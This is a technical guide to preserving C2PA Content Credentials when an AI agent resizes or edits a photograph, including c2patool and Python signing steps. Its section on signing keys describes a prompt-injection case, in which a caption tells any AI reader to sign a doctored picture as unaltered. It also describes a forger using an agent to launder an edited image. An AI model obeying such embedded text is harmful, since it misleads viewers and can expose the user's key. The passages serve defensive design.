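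The current version of the assertion is `c2pa.ingredient.v3`. The Content Authenticity Initiative tells developers in *Writing ingredients* to write only this version, but its own software writes a version 2 ingredient if the manifest uses an older form of claim. Version 2 does not support all the checks described below.

After a correct resize, the store of the smaller photograph would look roughly like this:

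```
c2pa                              manifest store
├── urn:c2pa:...A                 the camera's manifest, unchanged
└── urn:c2pa:...B                 the agent's manifest (active)
    ├── c2pa.assertions
    │   ├── c2pa.actions.v2       c2pa.opened, c2pa.transcoded
    │   ├── c2pa.ingredient.v3    relationship: parentOf
    │   │                         activeManifest -> manifest A
    │   │                         claimSignature -> signature in A
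    │   │                         validationResults: codes for the original
    │   └── c2pa.hash.data        hash of the smaller file
    ├── c2pa.claim.v2
    └── c2pa.signature
```

The `activeManifest` field contains the address and hash of the camera's manifest, and the `claimSignature` field contains the address and hash of the camera's signature. The agent's claim contains a hash of the ingredient assertion, so the agent's signature indirectly protects the record of which camera manifest the copy came from. If someone later swaps in a manifest from a different camera, its hash won't match the recorded one.

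The `validationResults` field records what the editing tool found when it checked the original. C2PA does use "shall" here, so a tool that adds an ingredient must act as a validator, run the full validation procedure on that ingredient and store the resulting codes in the new manifest. The tool may also record which version of the specification and which trust list it used.

In Ota's experiment with the Truepic video, for example, the ingredient entry gives the original's filename and the relationship `parentOf`, followed by a list of successful checks. One is `timeStamp.validated`, with a note that the time-stamp matched and came from Truepic's own time-stamping service. Someone with only the half-size video can still read what c2patool found in the full-size one.

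This duty also means that the tool has to check the original while it still has the original's bytes. If an agent resizes the photograph and overwrites the file before checking, it may still have the camera's manifest in memory, but it cannot truthfully record that the original file matched that manifest.

### What a later validator can check

When a validator receives the smaller photograph, it checks the agent's manifest, then follows the ingredient assertion to the camera's manifest and checks that too. If the camera's manifest had an ingredient of its own, the validator would follow that as well. It produces one combined report on every manifest it can reach this way.

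A manifest that no ingredient assertion cites does not appear in that report. C2PA has allowed a store to contain such manifests since version 2.2. If an agent copies the camera's manifest into the new store but starts its own manifest with `c2pa.created`, the camera's record is in the file, but an ordinary viewer may never see it.

Software that reads the report should also check the order of the manifests. The active manifest comes last in a JUMBF store, but the C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* puts it first. A script that takes the last entry from a crJSON file would describe the photographer's copy using its oldest manifest.

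The validator has two ways to confirm that the camera's manifest is the one the agent cited. The simpler way is to hash the whole manifest and compare the result with the hash in `activeManifest`. This fails if someone has since redacted (removed) part of the camera's manifest, which C2PA permits. For example, if a newspaper redacts the GPS assertion from the camera's manifest in the photographer's copy before publication, the manifest's hash no longer matches the one the agent recorded.

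The `claimSignature` field exists for this situation. Redaction doesn't change the camera's signature, so its hash still matches, and the validator can then check the claim and the remaining assertions one by one. The newspaper's claim must list what the newspaper removed, so the validator can distinguish a declared redaction from a missing assertion. Only version 3 ingredients support this method. If the agent had written an older ingredient version, the newspaper's redaction would cause a validation failure in the agent's manifest.

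With the claim-signature method, the validator does not compare the camera's manifest with any image, because C2PA requires the hard-binding check only for the active manifest. Only the codes that the agent's tool recorded can show a later reader whether the original image still matched the camera's manifest when the agent opened it.

A forger can easily exploit this weakness if the tool doesn't check the incoming file against its manifest. Suppose the forger adds a warship to a signed photo of a harbour and leaves the camera's manifest in place. Any validator would now report a mismatch. The forger then gives the file to an agent and asks for a smaller copy. If the agent's tool skips the check, it writes a new manifest with a correct hash of the doctored pixels and cites the camera's manifest as the parent. The doctored picture now validates, because both signatures are genuine and the file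 matches the active manifest.

If the tool did what C2PA requires, the record would include `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`, and anyone who inspected the ingredient would see that the image had changed before the agent edited it. C2PA also asks authoring tools to display such warnings prominently so that a person can decide whether to continue. An agent working unattended should treat that code as a reason to stop and tell the user, since a new signature would make the problem harder to see.

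A later validator may get different results for the camera's manifest than the agent recorded, for example because an authority has revoked a certificate or the trust list has changed. C2PA's format has a field, `ingredientDeltas`, for recording how the new results for an ingredient's manifest differ from the old ones.

Many originals have no manifest. An agent can still open such a file, cite it as the parent and sign the result. A validator then issues the code `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, which C2PA classes as informational, so the new manifest can still be valid. A photograph from an ordinary phone should get this code, and so should one that had a camera manifest until a Pillow script removed it. The code does not distinguish between them. In the second case, the new manifest lacks the history recorded in the camera manifest.

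C2PA has a separate code, `manifest.inaccessible`, for an original whose manifest is on a server that the tool cannot reach. Agents may encounter this more often than desktop editors do, because they often work in sandboxes with no internet access. If the original's XMP links to a manifest, it would be false to record that the original has none.

### Standard and update manifests

C2PA has a second type of manifest, the update manifest, for changes to the record that do not change the digital content. An update manifest has no hash of the file, because the earlier hash still applies. It must have exactly one ingredient, the parent, and must not contain a thumbnail. The only actions it may contain are `c2pa.opened`, `c2pa.edited.metadata`, `c2pa.published` and `c2pa.redacted`.

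A resize, like any other edit that re-encodes the image, needs a standard manifest. If an agent attached an update manifest to the resized photograph instead, the validator would still check the image against the camera's hash, and the two wouldn't match. If the agent also listed the `c2pa.transcoded` action, the validator would return `manifest.update.invalid` before checking the hash.

Metadata edits are harder to classify. C2PA defines digital content as the pixels and the technical data that software needs to interpret them, such as a colour profile. Correcting a caption therefore leaves the digital content unchanged, and `c2pa.edited.metadata` is one of the actions permitted in an update manifest. But if the camera's hash covers the EXIF block, the correction breaks the match, and an update manifest cannot supply a new hash. The agent then needs a standard manifest even though the picture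 is the same. An update manifest is enough if the camera excluded the EXIF data from the hash, or if the only change is inside the manifest store.

A photographer may want the GPS position removed from a picture before she posts it. The position may be in both the EXIF data and an assertion in the camera's manifest. A tool that follows C2PA's rules can delete the EXIF field, redact the assertion, and write a new manifest that declares the redaction. This takes more work than stripping all the metadata with a single command. C2PA forbids the redaction of actions and hard bindings, so the camera's record would survive without the location.

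### How often to write a manifest

C2PA recommends writing a manifest when something significant happens to an asset, such as its creation or an export from an editor, and otherwise as rarely as possible. It recommends this because each manifest needs a signature, which may involve requests to online services, and because a file with fewer manifests is easier to validate.

Agents tend to produce many intermediate files, and giving each one a manifest would be wasteful. An agent preparing the harbour photograph might straighten it, try three crops, adjust the brightness and test several quality settings, saving twenty files when the photographer wants only one. If each file were the parent of the next, the last would carry the camera's manifest and twenty more. C2PA suggests reserving 25 kilobytes of padding for each signature, so those twenty manifests would contain 500 kilobytes of padding,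 perhaps more than the picture itself. C2PA allows tools to compress manifests, which would recover much of that space, but a reader would still have to work through twenty entries to learn that an agent had resized a photograph.

Under the sensible reading of the guidance, the agent should sign only the file it delivers, not its scratch files. The single new manifest would cite the camera's original as the parent and list every step that affected the final picture. It would omit the crops the agent rejected, because they are not part of the file's history.

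An agent that signs only at the end must name the original image as the parent, however many intermediate files it creates. Ordinary library calls produce those files without manifests, so if the agent names one of them as the parent, the record will contain `ingredient.unknownProvenance` and the history will no longer include the camera. The agent therefore has to validate the original at the start and keep it unchanged. If it hands its work to a second agent halfway through, it must either pass on the original as well or treat the handover as an export and sign the file at that point.

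Websites often need the same picture in several sizes, and each size needs its own manifest to have credentials. If a tool delivers twenty files made from one photo, all twenty can cite the camera's original as their parent. Each file's manifest store then contains only the camera's manifest and the file's own, because the files do not form a chain.

### Four harder cases

A 150-pixel thumbnail of the harbour photograph follows the same rules as any other rendition. It needs a standard manifest with a `c2pa.opened` action that identifies the original as the parent, and a `c2pa.transcoded` action. If the agent trims the picture to a square, it should also add `c2pa.cropped` and consider what the crop removes. The thumbnail may take up only 8 kilobytes, far less than the padding for one signature. C2PA accepts an external manifest when the manifest store would be larger than the digital content,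 so the agent could put the manifest on a server and link to it in the thumbnail's XMP. Leaving the manifest out seems reasonable when the thumbnail leads to a full-size picture with its own credentials. Thumbnails that a tool stores inside a manifest are assertions and need no manifest of their own.

When an agent makes a collage of three credentialed photographs, the required manifest depends on how the script builds the image. If the script pastes all three onto a blank canvas, the manifest begins with `c2pa.created`, and a `c2pa.placed` action cites all three as `componentOf` ingredients. If the script opens one photograph and pastes the other two on top, the manifest begins with `c2pa.opened`, with the first photograph as the parent and only the other two as components. Marking all three as parents produces `manifest.multipleParents`.

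The tool should put the manifests of all three photographs into the collage's store. If each photograph has one manifest from a camera and one from an editor, the store ends up with seven, including the new one for the collage. If two of the photographs are crops of the same frame and share a camera manifest, the store needs only one copy of it. If the two copies differ, perhaps because someone redacted one, the tool must keep both and give the copy it is adding a new label.

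Converting a PNG to JPEG re-encodes the image even at full size, so the agent needs a standard manifest with `c2pa.opened` and `c2pa.transcoded`. It could add `c2pa.converted` to record the change of format. `c2pa.repackaged` would be wrong, because it is for moving encoded data into a new container without re-encoding it. The conversion is not editorial unless the PNG had transparent areas. In that case the agent had to choose a background colour, and a logo that was readable on white may have become invisible on black. A careful agent would record the fill as a separate action.

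**An image may be used only as a prompt**, as when the photographer gives the harbour picture to an image generator and asks for a watercolour of a different town in the same colours. The watercolour is a new picture, so its manifest begins with `c2pa.created` and a source type that identifies it as the output of a trained model. The photograph is an `inputTo` ingredient. Calling the photograph the parent would suggest that the watercolour is an edited version of a real photograph, the sort of confusion that Content Credentials are meant to prevent.

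If a photographer asks an image generator to remove a boat from her photograph of a harbour, the photograph is the parent and the manifest begins with `c2pa.opened`. A request to redraw the same harbour in watercolour, with every boat in its place, falls between an edit and a new work. C2PA lists a seed image as an example of `inputTo`, which favours treating the result as a new work. Viewers might reasonably want to know that the scene came from a photograph, and they can still learn this from the `inputTo` entry. The entry may also reveal more than the photographer intended, because the camera's manifest should travel with the ingredient and may include where she took the picture.

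## Writing a new manifest after a resize, step by step

The photographer's agent can give the smaller harbour picture valid credentials with either of two free tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative, c2patool or a Python library. The commands below follow *Using C2PA Tool*, the docs.rs manual for c2patool 0.26.68. Ota's video experiment used the same sequence with an older version, and its output shows what a correct result looks like.

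### Reading the original

The agent starts with the camera's file, before any other program touches it:

```shell
c2patool harbour.jpg > original.json
c2patool harbour.jpg --info
```

Without options, c2patool validates the file and prints its manifests as JSON, which the agent saves for later comparison. The shorter `--info` report gives the size of the manifest store, the number of manifests and the address of any manifest on a server. If either report contains a hash mismatch, the agent should stop and tell the photographer. Neither command checks the camera's certificate against C2PA's trust list unless the agent adds the `trust` subcommand and a copy of the list.

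The simplest way to preserve the camera's record is to leave `harbour.jpg` alone and save the smaller picture under another name. If the job requires replacing the original, the agent can extract the record first:

```shell
c2patool harbour.jpg --ingredient --output ./harbour-ingredient
```

This creates a folder with a thumbnail, a binary copy of the manifest store and a JSON file that includes the validation results. c2patool accepts the folder in place of the original when it signs the new picture. But the folder is a poor substitute for the original file, because nobody can check the camera's hash again once that file is gone.

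### The manifest definition

The agent then describes its edit in a JSON file, here called `manifest.json`:

```json
{
  "assertions": [
    {
      "label": "c2pa.actions.v2",
      "created": true,
      "data": {
        "actions": [
          {
            "action": "c2pa.transcoded",
            "softwareAgent": {
              "name": "Example Image Agent",
              "version": "1.0"
            },
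            "description": "Resized from 4000 x 3000 to 1200 x 900 with Pillow"
          }
        ],
        "allActionsIncluded": true
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`label` identifies the assertion as a list of actions in the current format, and `action` gives the standard name for the edit. `description` is free text for human readers. `allActionsIncluded` marks the list as complete.

The definition leaves out the `c2pa.opened` action and the ingredient because c2patool adds both. It also leaves out the hash, which c2patool computes while signing.

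The `created` field is easy to overlook, but without it C2PA does not attribute the record of the resize to the signer. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, the software treats only the hard binding as a created assertion by default, and everything else, including the ingredient assertion, as gathered. A developer who wants the signer to vouch for the parent as well has to list `c2pa.ingredient` under `created_assertion_labels` in the tool's settings file.

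`softwareAgent` is C2PA's term for any program that performs an action, whether or not it involves AI. Its value must be an object with a name and, optionally, a version. Older examples use a plain string, and a sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's c2patool documentation still does so in a version 2 actions assertion. An agent that copies the sample may produce a badly formed manifest.

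The agent's name seems more useful here than Pillow's, because a reader will want to know which product handled the photograph. A manifest from Photoshop likewise gives Photoshop's name, not those of its internal libraries. The description can mention Pillow, which also makes it clear that no image generator was involved. The agent's name may not appear anywhere else in the manifest. When Ota set the `claim_generator` field to "MyTestSigner/0.1", c2patool replaced it with the name of its own library.

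### Signing the smaller picture

The agent runs the Pillow script from earlier, which writes `harbour-1200.jpg` without a manifest, and then signs the result:

```shell
c2patool harbour-1200.jpg -m manifest.json -p harbour.jpg \
    -o harbour-1200-signed.jpg
```

The `-p` option specifies the parent image, `harbour.jpg`. c2patool reads the camera's manifest store from that file, validates it, and writes a `parentOf` ingredient and a `c2pa.opened` action that refers to it. It takes the pixels from `harbour-1200.jpg`, hashes the new file, signs the claim and checks the signature. The definition doesn't specify a key, so the tool uses a built-in test key and prints a warning. A real deployment needs its own certificate, preferably with a separate signing program so that the private key never passes through c2patool.

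c2patool also has an `--update` flag, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's release notes list under version 0.26.60, of 27 May 2026. The manual on docs.rs recommends it for "re-encoding or format conversion". That advice is wrong for this task, because a re-encoded picture needs a standard manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using Builder intents* describes the same option in the Python library as one for metadata-only changes, which agrees with the standard. In practice the agent would probably get an error first, because `--update` requires a source file that already has a manifest.

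### Reading back both generations

The agent should read the signed file back before it reports success. Ota's published output shows two manifests in the file. The active one belongs to the half-size video, and its ingredient gives the label of Truepic's original manifest, which appears in full below it. The active manifest's action list begins with the `c2pa.opened` entry that c2patool inserted, followed by the `c2pa.edited` action from Ota's definition. The validator returned `ingredient.manifest.validated`, which confirms that Truepic's manifest matches the hash in the new ingredient assertion.

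The same output includes the failure code `signingCredential.expired` for the original, although the overall state is "Valid". Truepic signed the video in February 2023, and the signing certificate had expired by the time of the experiment. c2patool also reported the certificate behind Truepic's time-stamp as untrusted, which is probably why it could not rely on the date of signing. Like the code for an unlisted signer, this code does not indicate damage to the file.

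A short script can check that the new manifest really leads back to the camera:

```python
import json, subprocess

def read(path):
    return json.loads(subprocess.check_output(["c2patool", path]))

before = json.load(open("original.json"))
after = read("harbour-1200-signed.jpg")

new = after["manifests"][after["active_manifest"]]
parents = [i for i in new["ingredients"]
           if i["relationship"] == "parentOf"]

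assert after["validation_state"] in ("Valid", "Trusted")
assert len(parents) == 1
assert parents[0].get("active_manifest") == before["active_manifest"]
```

The last line, which matters most, compares the label of the parent's manifest with the label the agent saved at the start, so it fails if the agent cited the wrong file.

The agent should also check what the camera's manifest makes public. Ota's half-size video still contains the latitude, longitude, altitude and phone orientation that the phone recorded. The bare Pillow script removes the GPS position from the photographer's EXIF data, but if the camera also put the position in an assertion, signing the copy with the camera's manifest publishes it again. If the photographer wanted the location removed, the agent has to redact that assertion.

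### The same edit in Python

An agent that already works in Python may prefer the library, whose `Builder` class assembles and signs a manifest. This version reuses the same definition and assumes that the developer has set up a `signer` with a key and certificate:

```python
import json
from c2pa import Builder, C2paBuilderIntent

definition = json.load(open("manifest.json"))

with Builder(definition) as builder:
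    builder.set_intent(C2paBuilderIntent.EDIT)

    with open("harbour.jpg", "rb") as original:
        builder.add_ingredient(
            {"title": "harbour.jpg", "relationship": "parentOf"},
            "image/jpeg", original)

    with open("harbour-1200.jpg", "rb") as source, \
         open("harbour-1200-signed.jpg", "wb") as dest:
        builder.sign(signer, "image/jpeg", source, dest)
```

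The "intent" sets which kind of edit the library records, and `EDIT` makes it add `c2pa.opened`. As the Content Authenticity Initiative's *selective manifests* explains, `add_ingredient` stores the camera's manifest but does not copy its assertions into the new one. The agent therefore makes no claims of its own about the camera model or when the photo was taken.

If the agent leaves out `add_ingredient`, the library uses the file passed to `sign` as the parent. That file is the resized picture, which has lost its manifest. The code runs without an error and produces a valid manifest that has no connection to the camera.

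A sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide to intents passes `original.jpg` as the source and `edited.jpg` as the destination, with a misleading comment that the builder "writes the new manifest into" the edited file. `sign` copies the picture from the source, so if the agent had already saved its resized picture as `edited.jpg`, the sample would overwrite it with the full-size original and a new manifest. The result would validate, so only a check of the width would reveal the error.

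### Whether `c2pa.created` needs an ingredient

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide to actions, every manifest must start with `c2pa.opened` or `c2pa.created`, and "Each of these actions need to have an associated ingredient." An agent could reasonably conclude from this that a new picture needs an ingredient too.

A `c2pa.created` action doesn't need an ingredient. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard requires validators to reject `c2pa.opened`, `c2pa.placed` and `c2pa.removed` if they cite no ingredient, but `c2pa.created` is not on that list. The guide has a sentence to the contrary, but its own sample of `c2pa.created` has no ingredient, and a later passage on which actions need one leaves `c2pa.created` out. The Python library even returns an error if a manifest with the `CREATE` intent has a parent. The guide's sentence is probably a drafting mistake and true only of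 `c2pa.opened`.

The later passage has a smaller error. It gives `c2pa.transcoded` as an action that must cite an ingredient, which version 2.3 leaves optional.

### Mistakes that still validate

Several of the likeliest mistakes produce a manifest that passes validation:

| Mistake | What the verifier reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the resized file without naming the original | `ingredient.unknownProvenance` | Valid, but without the camera's history |
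| Declaring `c2pa.created`, with no ingredient | No error | Valid, but with a false origin |
| Adding the original as `componentOf` and letting the tool pick the parent | `ingredient.unknownProvenance` for the resized file | Valid, but with the original in the wrong role |
| Writing `c2pa.opened` by hand and citing a `componentOf` ingredient | `assertion.action.ingredientMismatch` | Invalid |
| Changing metadata that the hash covers, after signing | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | Invalid |
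| Running the Pillow script again after signing | No manifest | No Content Credentials found |
| Overwriting the original before reading its manifest | `ingredient.unknownProvenance` | Valid, but the camera's history is lost |

The tools' defaults make the `componentOf` mistake harder to notice. If an agent writes every action itself, a wrong relationship causes a failure it can see and fix. With the `EDIT` intent, the library finds no `parentOf` ingredient, so it makes one from the resized file and attaches `c2pa.opened` to that. A validator can still follow the link to the camera's manifest in the store, but the new manifest lists the photograph as a component of the picture and an unknown file as its source.

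Sample code can also lead an agent to the wrong first action. One sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Manifests, working stores, and archives* adds an "Original asset" as the parent and then declares `c2pa.created` with the source type for AI-generated media. If the photographer's agent adapted this sample, the manifest would label her photograph as AI-generated. The same group's page on ingredients requires `c2pa.opened` for any parent, but the checks on actions in version 2.3 do not reject a parent combined with `c2pa.created`, so a verifier might well accept the manifest.

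The agent can repair most of these mistakes by signing the unsigned picture again with the right parent. The main exception is overwriting the only original, which c2patool only partly guards against. It normally returns an error if the output file already exists, but `-f` disables this check, and agents often add such flags to stop a script from failing. Giving the output the same name as the source also overwrites the source.

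Signing has to be the last step, because even a correct manifest is wasted if a website's upload system recompresses the picture afterwards.

### What it costs

The new file has to hold both the camera's manifest store and the agent's manifest, and their sizes vary. A sample hash in the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation excludes 51,179 bytes for the manifest store, while the picture on ExifTool's forum excluded 13,442. Thumbnails probably explain much of the variation. When c2patool uses a separate signing program, it also reserves 20,000 bytes for the signature by default. A 1,200-pixel JPEG might take up 250 kilobytes, so a 51-kilobyte store would make it about a fifth larger, compared with 1 per cent for a 5-megabyte original. The agent can check the actual size of the store with `--info`.

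The manual gives no timings. Hashing a file this small should take a few milliseconds at most, so starting the program and waiting for online services will usually take longer than the cryptography. The `--no_signing_verify` option saves some time by skipping the check after signing, but an agent that uses it needs to run a validator separately.

A network connection is optional for some of the work. These are the steps that may need one:

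- **Time-stamping.** If the definition includes a `ta_url` field, c2patool asks that service to confirm the time of signing. Ota used one run by DigiCert. Without a time-stamp, a later validator can't establish that the signature predates the certificate's expiry.
- **Remote signing.** An organisation may keep its key on a server, and the agent then needs a connection for every signature.
- **Trust lists.** According to docs.rs, the `trust` subcommand makes several requests each time it runs. An agent that processes a folder of pictures should save the lists locally.
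- **Revocation checks.** A validator may ask the certificate authority whether it has revoked a certificate. C2PA makes this optional because the request can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking.

An agent in an offline sandbox can sign with a local key and check the hashes, but it can't get a time-stamp for the file or current revocation information.

c2patool's output must have the same file type as its input, so to turn a PNG into a JPEG, the agent first converts it with Pillow, then signs the JPEG and names the PNG as the parent. An older manual, docs.rs' *c2patool*, lists JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP, HEIC and SVG among the supported types, and PDF as read-only. An agent should check the current list before it promises a credentialed file.

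### When the agent has no signer

Many agents will have no certificate, which is easy to miss because c2patool can still sign files with its built-in test key. Anyone who downloads the tool can sign with the same key, so the signature doesn't show who made the file. An agent should use that key only for tests and never deliver the result as an image with Content Credentials.

The best fallback is to deliver the smaller picture without a manifest and keep the original beside it under a clear name. This requires no signing key, and the camera's manifest still validates against the original. For a website, the agent can also suggest that the photographer link the smaller picture to the original.

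c2patool can store the new manifest outside the image. With `--sidecar`, it writes the manifest to a separate `.c2pa` file, and with `--remote`, it puts a web address for the manifest in the image. Someone still has to sign the manifest in both cases. A sidecar file is also easy to lose, since a person who uploads the JPEG will probably leave the `.c2pa` file behind.

Without a signer, the agent can only store the camera's old manifest outside the image, using the `--ingredient` command. This preserves the record for someone who later has access to a signing key, but it does not give the smaller picture credentials.

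Whichever fallback it uses, the agent should report the loss in its final message, where the photographer will see it: "I saved the smaller picture as harbour-1200.jpg. It does not have the camera's Content Credentials, because I have no certificate to sign a new version. Your original, harbour.jpg, is unchanged and still has them."

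## Who can sign for an agent's edit

When the photographer's agent signs the smaller harbour picture, the signer vouches for the agent's description of its edit and for its record that the camera's original passed validation when the agent opened it. A later viewer, who has only the smaller file, can rarely check either statement. C2PA expects viewers to use the recorded validation result when deciding how far to trust the file, so they are relying on the signer.

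C2PA also holds signers responsible for some unrecorded edits. It says that whoever signs a picture after an unrecorded crop "implicitly attests" to the crop. That is a lot of responsibility for an agent that only resizes pictures, and it gives the agent's developer another reason to refuse files that fail validation.

Anyone can sign with c2patool and its public test key, so C2PA bases its trust model on the signer's identity. A newspaper and an anonymous account could sign identical statements about the same picture. Both signatures would be equally valid cryptographically, but the newspaper has a reputation to lose and readers know where to complain.

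The certificate will often name a company rather than the person who asked for the edit, because C2PA leaves human identity out of its core standard. An extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation use their own credential to sign a list of chosen assertions in the manifest. The photographer could endorse the agent's resize this way, but she would have to approve each endorsement herself, because an agent with free use of her credential could endorse its own work.

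### Four places to keep the key

The photographer's agent could sign with a key on her computer, a key its developer holds, a remote signing service, or a certificate that no authority has issued.

| Arrangement | Who controls the key | What a verifier displays |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the user's machine | The user, and often any program she runs | The organisation named in her certificate, if any; usually "Valid" |
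| Developer's key | The company that makes the agent | The developer's name; "Trusted" if the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list |
| Remote signing service | The service; the agent has only a password or token | The name in the certificate the service uses; "Trusted" on the same condition |
| Self-signed or test certificate | Whoever made it, or everyone in the case of c2patool's test key | At best "Valid", from an unknown source |

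Each arrangement has to cope with prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text inside a file for the user's instructions. Suppose a stranger sends the photographer a harbour picture with a warship painted in. The caption field contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to sign the picture as an unaltered photograph. If the agent obeys, it will attach a genuine signature to a false statement.

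**A key on the user's machine** gives the least protection, because an agent that can run commands can usually read the key file. A misled agent could sign the warship picture, or send the key to the stranger, who could then sign anything in the photographer's name. Keeping the key in a hardware chip prevents the agent from sending it to anyone, but the agent could still sign a false picture. A confirmation prompt helps only if it shows the photographer the picture and the statements she is about to sign.

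An individual user can't easily buy a certificate that gives a "Trusted" result. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* describes an email certificate as usually the simplest and cheapest kind for signing manifests. But since version 2.2, C2PA has restricted its trust list to certificates marked specifically for signing claims. DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates* describes how camera makers can get these certificates and store the private key on the camera. The maker of a desktop agent could try something similar, with a separate certificate for each installation.

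**If the agent's developer holds the signing key**, the developer can keep it outside the sandbox where the agent runs its scripts. A misled agent then cannot steal the key, but it can still submit a false manifest. If the developer's server signs whatever the model writes, the warship picture will carry the developer's name and may get a "Trusted" result.

The best defence is for the developer's own code to do the resize. The agent would supply the original and a width, and that code would validate the file, scale it, write the list of actions and sign the result. The agent could still choose the wrong file, but it could not paint a warship into the image and record the edit as a resize. If the agent needs to use its own script, the developer's code could shrink the original separately and refuse to sign if the two results differ too much. This check would work for resizing, conversion and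 recompression, but not for retouching.

**A remote signing service** has similar strengths. It can log requests, limit their number and cut off one misled agent without revoking a certificate that other customers use. But it can check only what it receives. If the agent sends just the claim, the service receives hashes but not the picture. If the service receives the finished picture but not the original, it cannot tell whether the agent resized the original or repainted it.

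The signing key for **c2patool's test certificate** is publicly available, so a forger can use it directly without misleading an agent. On a page of sample files that carry this certificate, C2PA reports that its Verify tool displays the credential as "issued by an unknown source". A private self-signed certificate is somewhat more useful. A newspaper could set its own validators to accept the one its agents use, though outsiders would still see an unknown signer.

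### The conformance programme

A developer that wants a "Trusted" result has to go through C2PA's conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025. It assesses products that write credentials, products that validate them, and the authorities that issue certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA still used those figures in its 8 July guidance and warned buyers of a queue.

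Those totals don't show whether any of the 54 products is a general-purpose agent or a code-execution tool. Anyone choosing an agent can look it up by name in C2PA's public Conformance Explorer. Finding the company there isn't enough, because the programme lists individual products, and a company whose image generator has passed may also sell an agent that hasn't.

An applicant that writes credentials must describe its security architecture, including how it generates and stores keys and how it guards against misconfiguration, abuse and exploitation. The programme has two assurance levels, and the signing certificate records which one applies. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible and Level 2 as requiring stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones. An installation can have a lower level than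 its product's maximum.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the level indicates how confident a viewer can be that signed claims reflect the product's "intended behavior". Prompt injection makes this hard to promise for an agent. C2PA explained in its 2025 reply to critics that its requirements also cover the security of the environment that generates the credentials. An agent that runs arbitrary code where it assembles its manifests would have trouble meeting these requirements, which is another reason to move signing into separate code.

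Sources disagree on how closely anyone checks these answers. C2PA calls a pass an independent signal that a product works correctly. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, reports that applicants in the initial phase attest to their own compliance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found in April 2026 that certification still rested largely on self-reporting, with no examination of a product's functions or source code. A listing therefore shows that a company has signed a legal agreement and answered questions about its security, but it is weak evidence that the company's agent resists a malicious caption.

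### Digimarc's signing tools for agents

Digimarc (2026), a watermarking and authentication company, announced a signing service for agents on 28 May. The service runs as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI systems to call outside tools. Digimarc says agents can use the server to stamp files with C2PA credentials, verify them and retrieve their history, while the company manages the cryptography. On 16 June, Digimarc announced integrations with agent platforms from ServiceNow, Salesforce, Google and Microsoft.

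Digimarc says it issues a seal only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request all meet set criteria. These checks would stop an unknown program from requesting a signature, and might stop someone from altering a file between the edit and the signing. They may do little about an authorised agent that a caption has misled, because its identity, file and timing all meet the criteria even though its description of the edit is false.

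Digimarc's *Agentic Trust* warns that a manipulated file or a "poisoned instruction" can spread through connected systems, and the service is supposed to help organisations verify files before agents act on them. In the harbour example, this could catch a mismatch between the picture and the camera's manifest before the resize, but it would not help with a doctored picture that never had a manifest.

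All of this is Digimarc's own description. Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* reports that Digimarc launched the service with a select group of early partners, but includes no test results. A buyer should ask whose name is on the certificate and whether the service compares the edited picture with the original before signing.

### Naming the agent without calling the photograph AI-generated

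The manifest should show that an agent handled the picture without suggesting that a model generated it. The `softwareAgent` field already names the agent. A separate field, `digitalSourceType`, describes where the content came from, using terms from the press-standards body IPTC. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains the terms that matter here:

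- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for content that a model created entirely.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for existing content that someone has corrected, enhanced or added to with a generative model.
- `compositeSynthetic` is for a mix of elements, at least one of them AI-generated.
- `humanEdits` is for changes by a person.

None of these fits a resize in Pillow, so the agent should leave the source type out. If the photographer also asks it to remove a boat with a generative model, that action needs the second term. The two entries would look like this, with the IPTC address shortened:

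```json
[
  {
    "action": "c2pa.transcoded",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Agent", "version": "1.0" },
    "description": "Resized to 1200 x 900 with Pillow"
  },
  {
    "action": "c2pa.edited",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Model", "version": "2.0" },
    "digitalSourceType": ".../compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
    "description": "Removed a boat"
  }
]
```

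C2PA's documents are not entirely consistent about whether a resize by an AI agent should be labelled as AI. According to its explainer, `digitalSourceType` identifies any action that an AI system performed, which, read literally, includes such a resize. The 2026 paper's definitions are based on how the content was made. This is the more useful test, because a viewer who sees an AI label will assume that a model changed the picture. The paper also has a confusing sample that labels an AI enhancement of an existing picture with the term for content created entirely by a model.

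If an agent asks an image generator for a picture and gets back a file with no manifest, it can still record the AI origin by putting `digitalSourceType` on the ingredient. It must not do this for an ingredient whose manifest it also cites, because validators treat the combination as a failure.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

An agent's signer can record that an image came from AI or leave that out. Nemecek and colleagues use the term "authenticated fake" for an image whose validly signed edit history omits its AI origin while a watermark in the picture still reveals it. They made the examples described earlier without breaking any cryptography, because a validator checks whether anyone has altered the signed statements, not whether the signer left something out.

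The experiment used a self-signed certificate, so an ordinary verifier would have reported an unknown signer. The result therefore doesn't show that a product on C2PA's list would sign such a manifest. But a trusted certificate would not make an omission easier to detect. The proposed remedy, checking the manifest and watermark together, works only if the generator added a watermark that the detector can read.

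C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". It is less careful on its website, where it tells consumers they can trust that the data "was captured correctly" because a trusted implementation signed it. A reader could easily take this as a promise that the signed statements are true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticizes C2PA's advocates for sometimes overstating what the system delivers.

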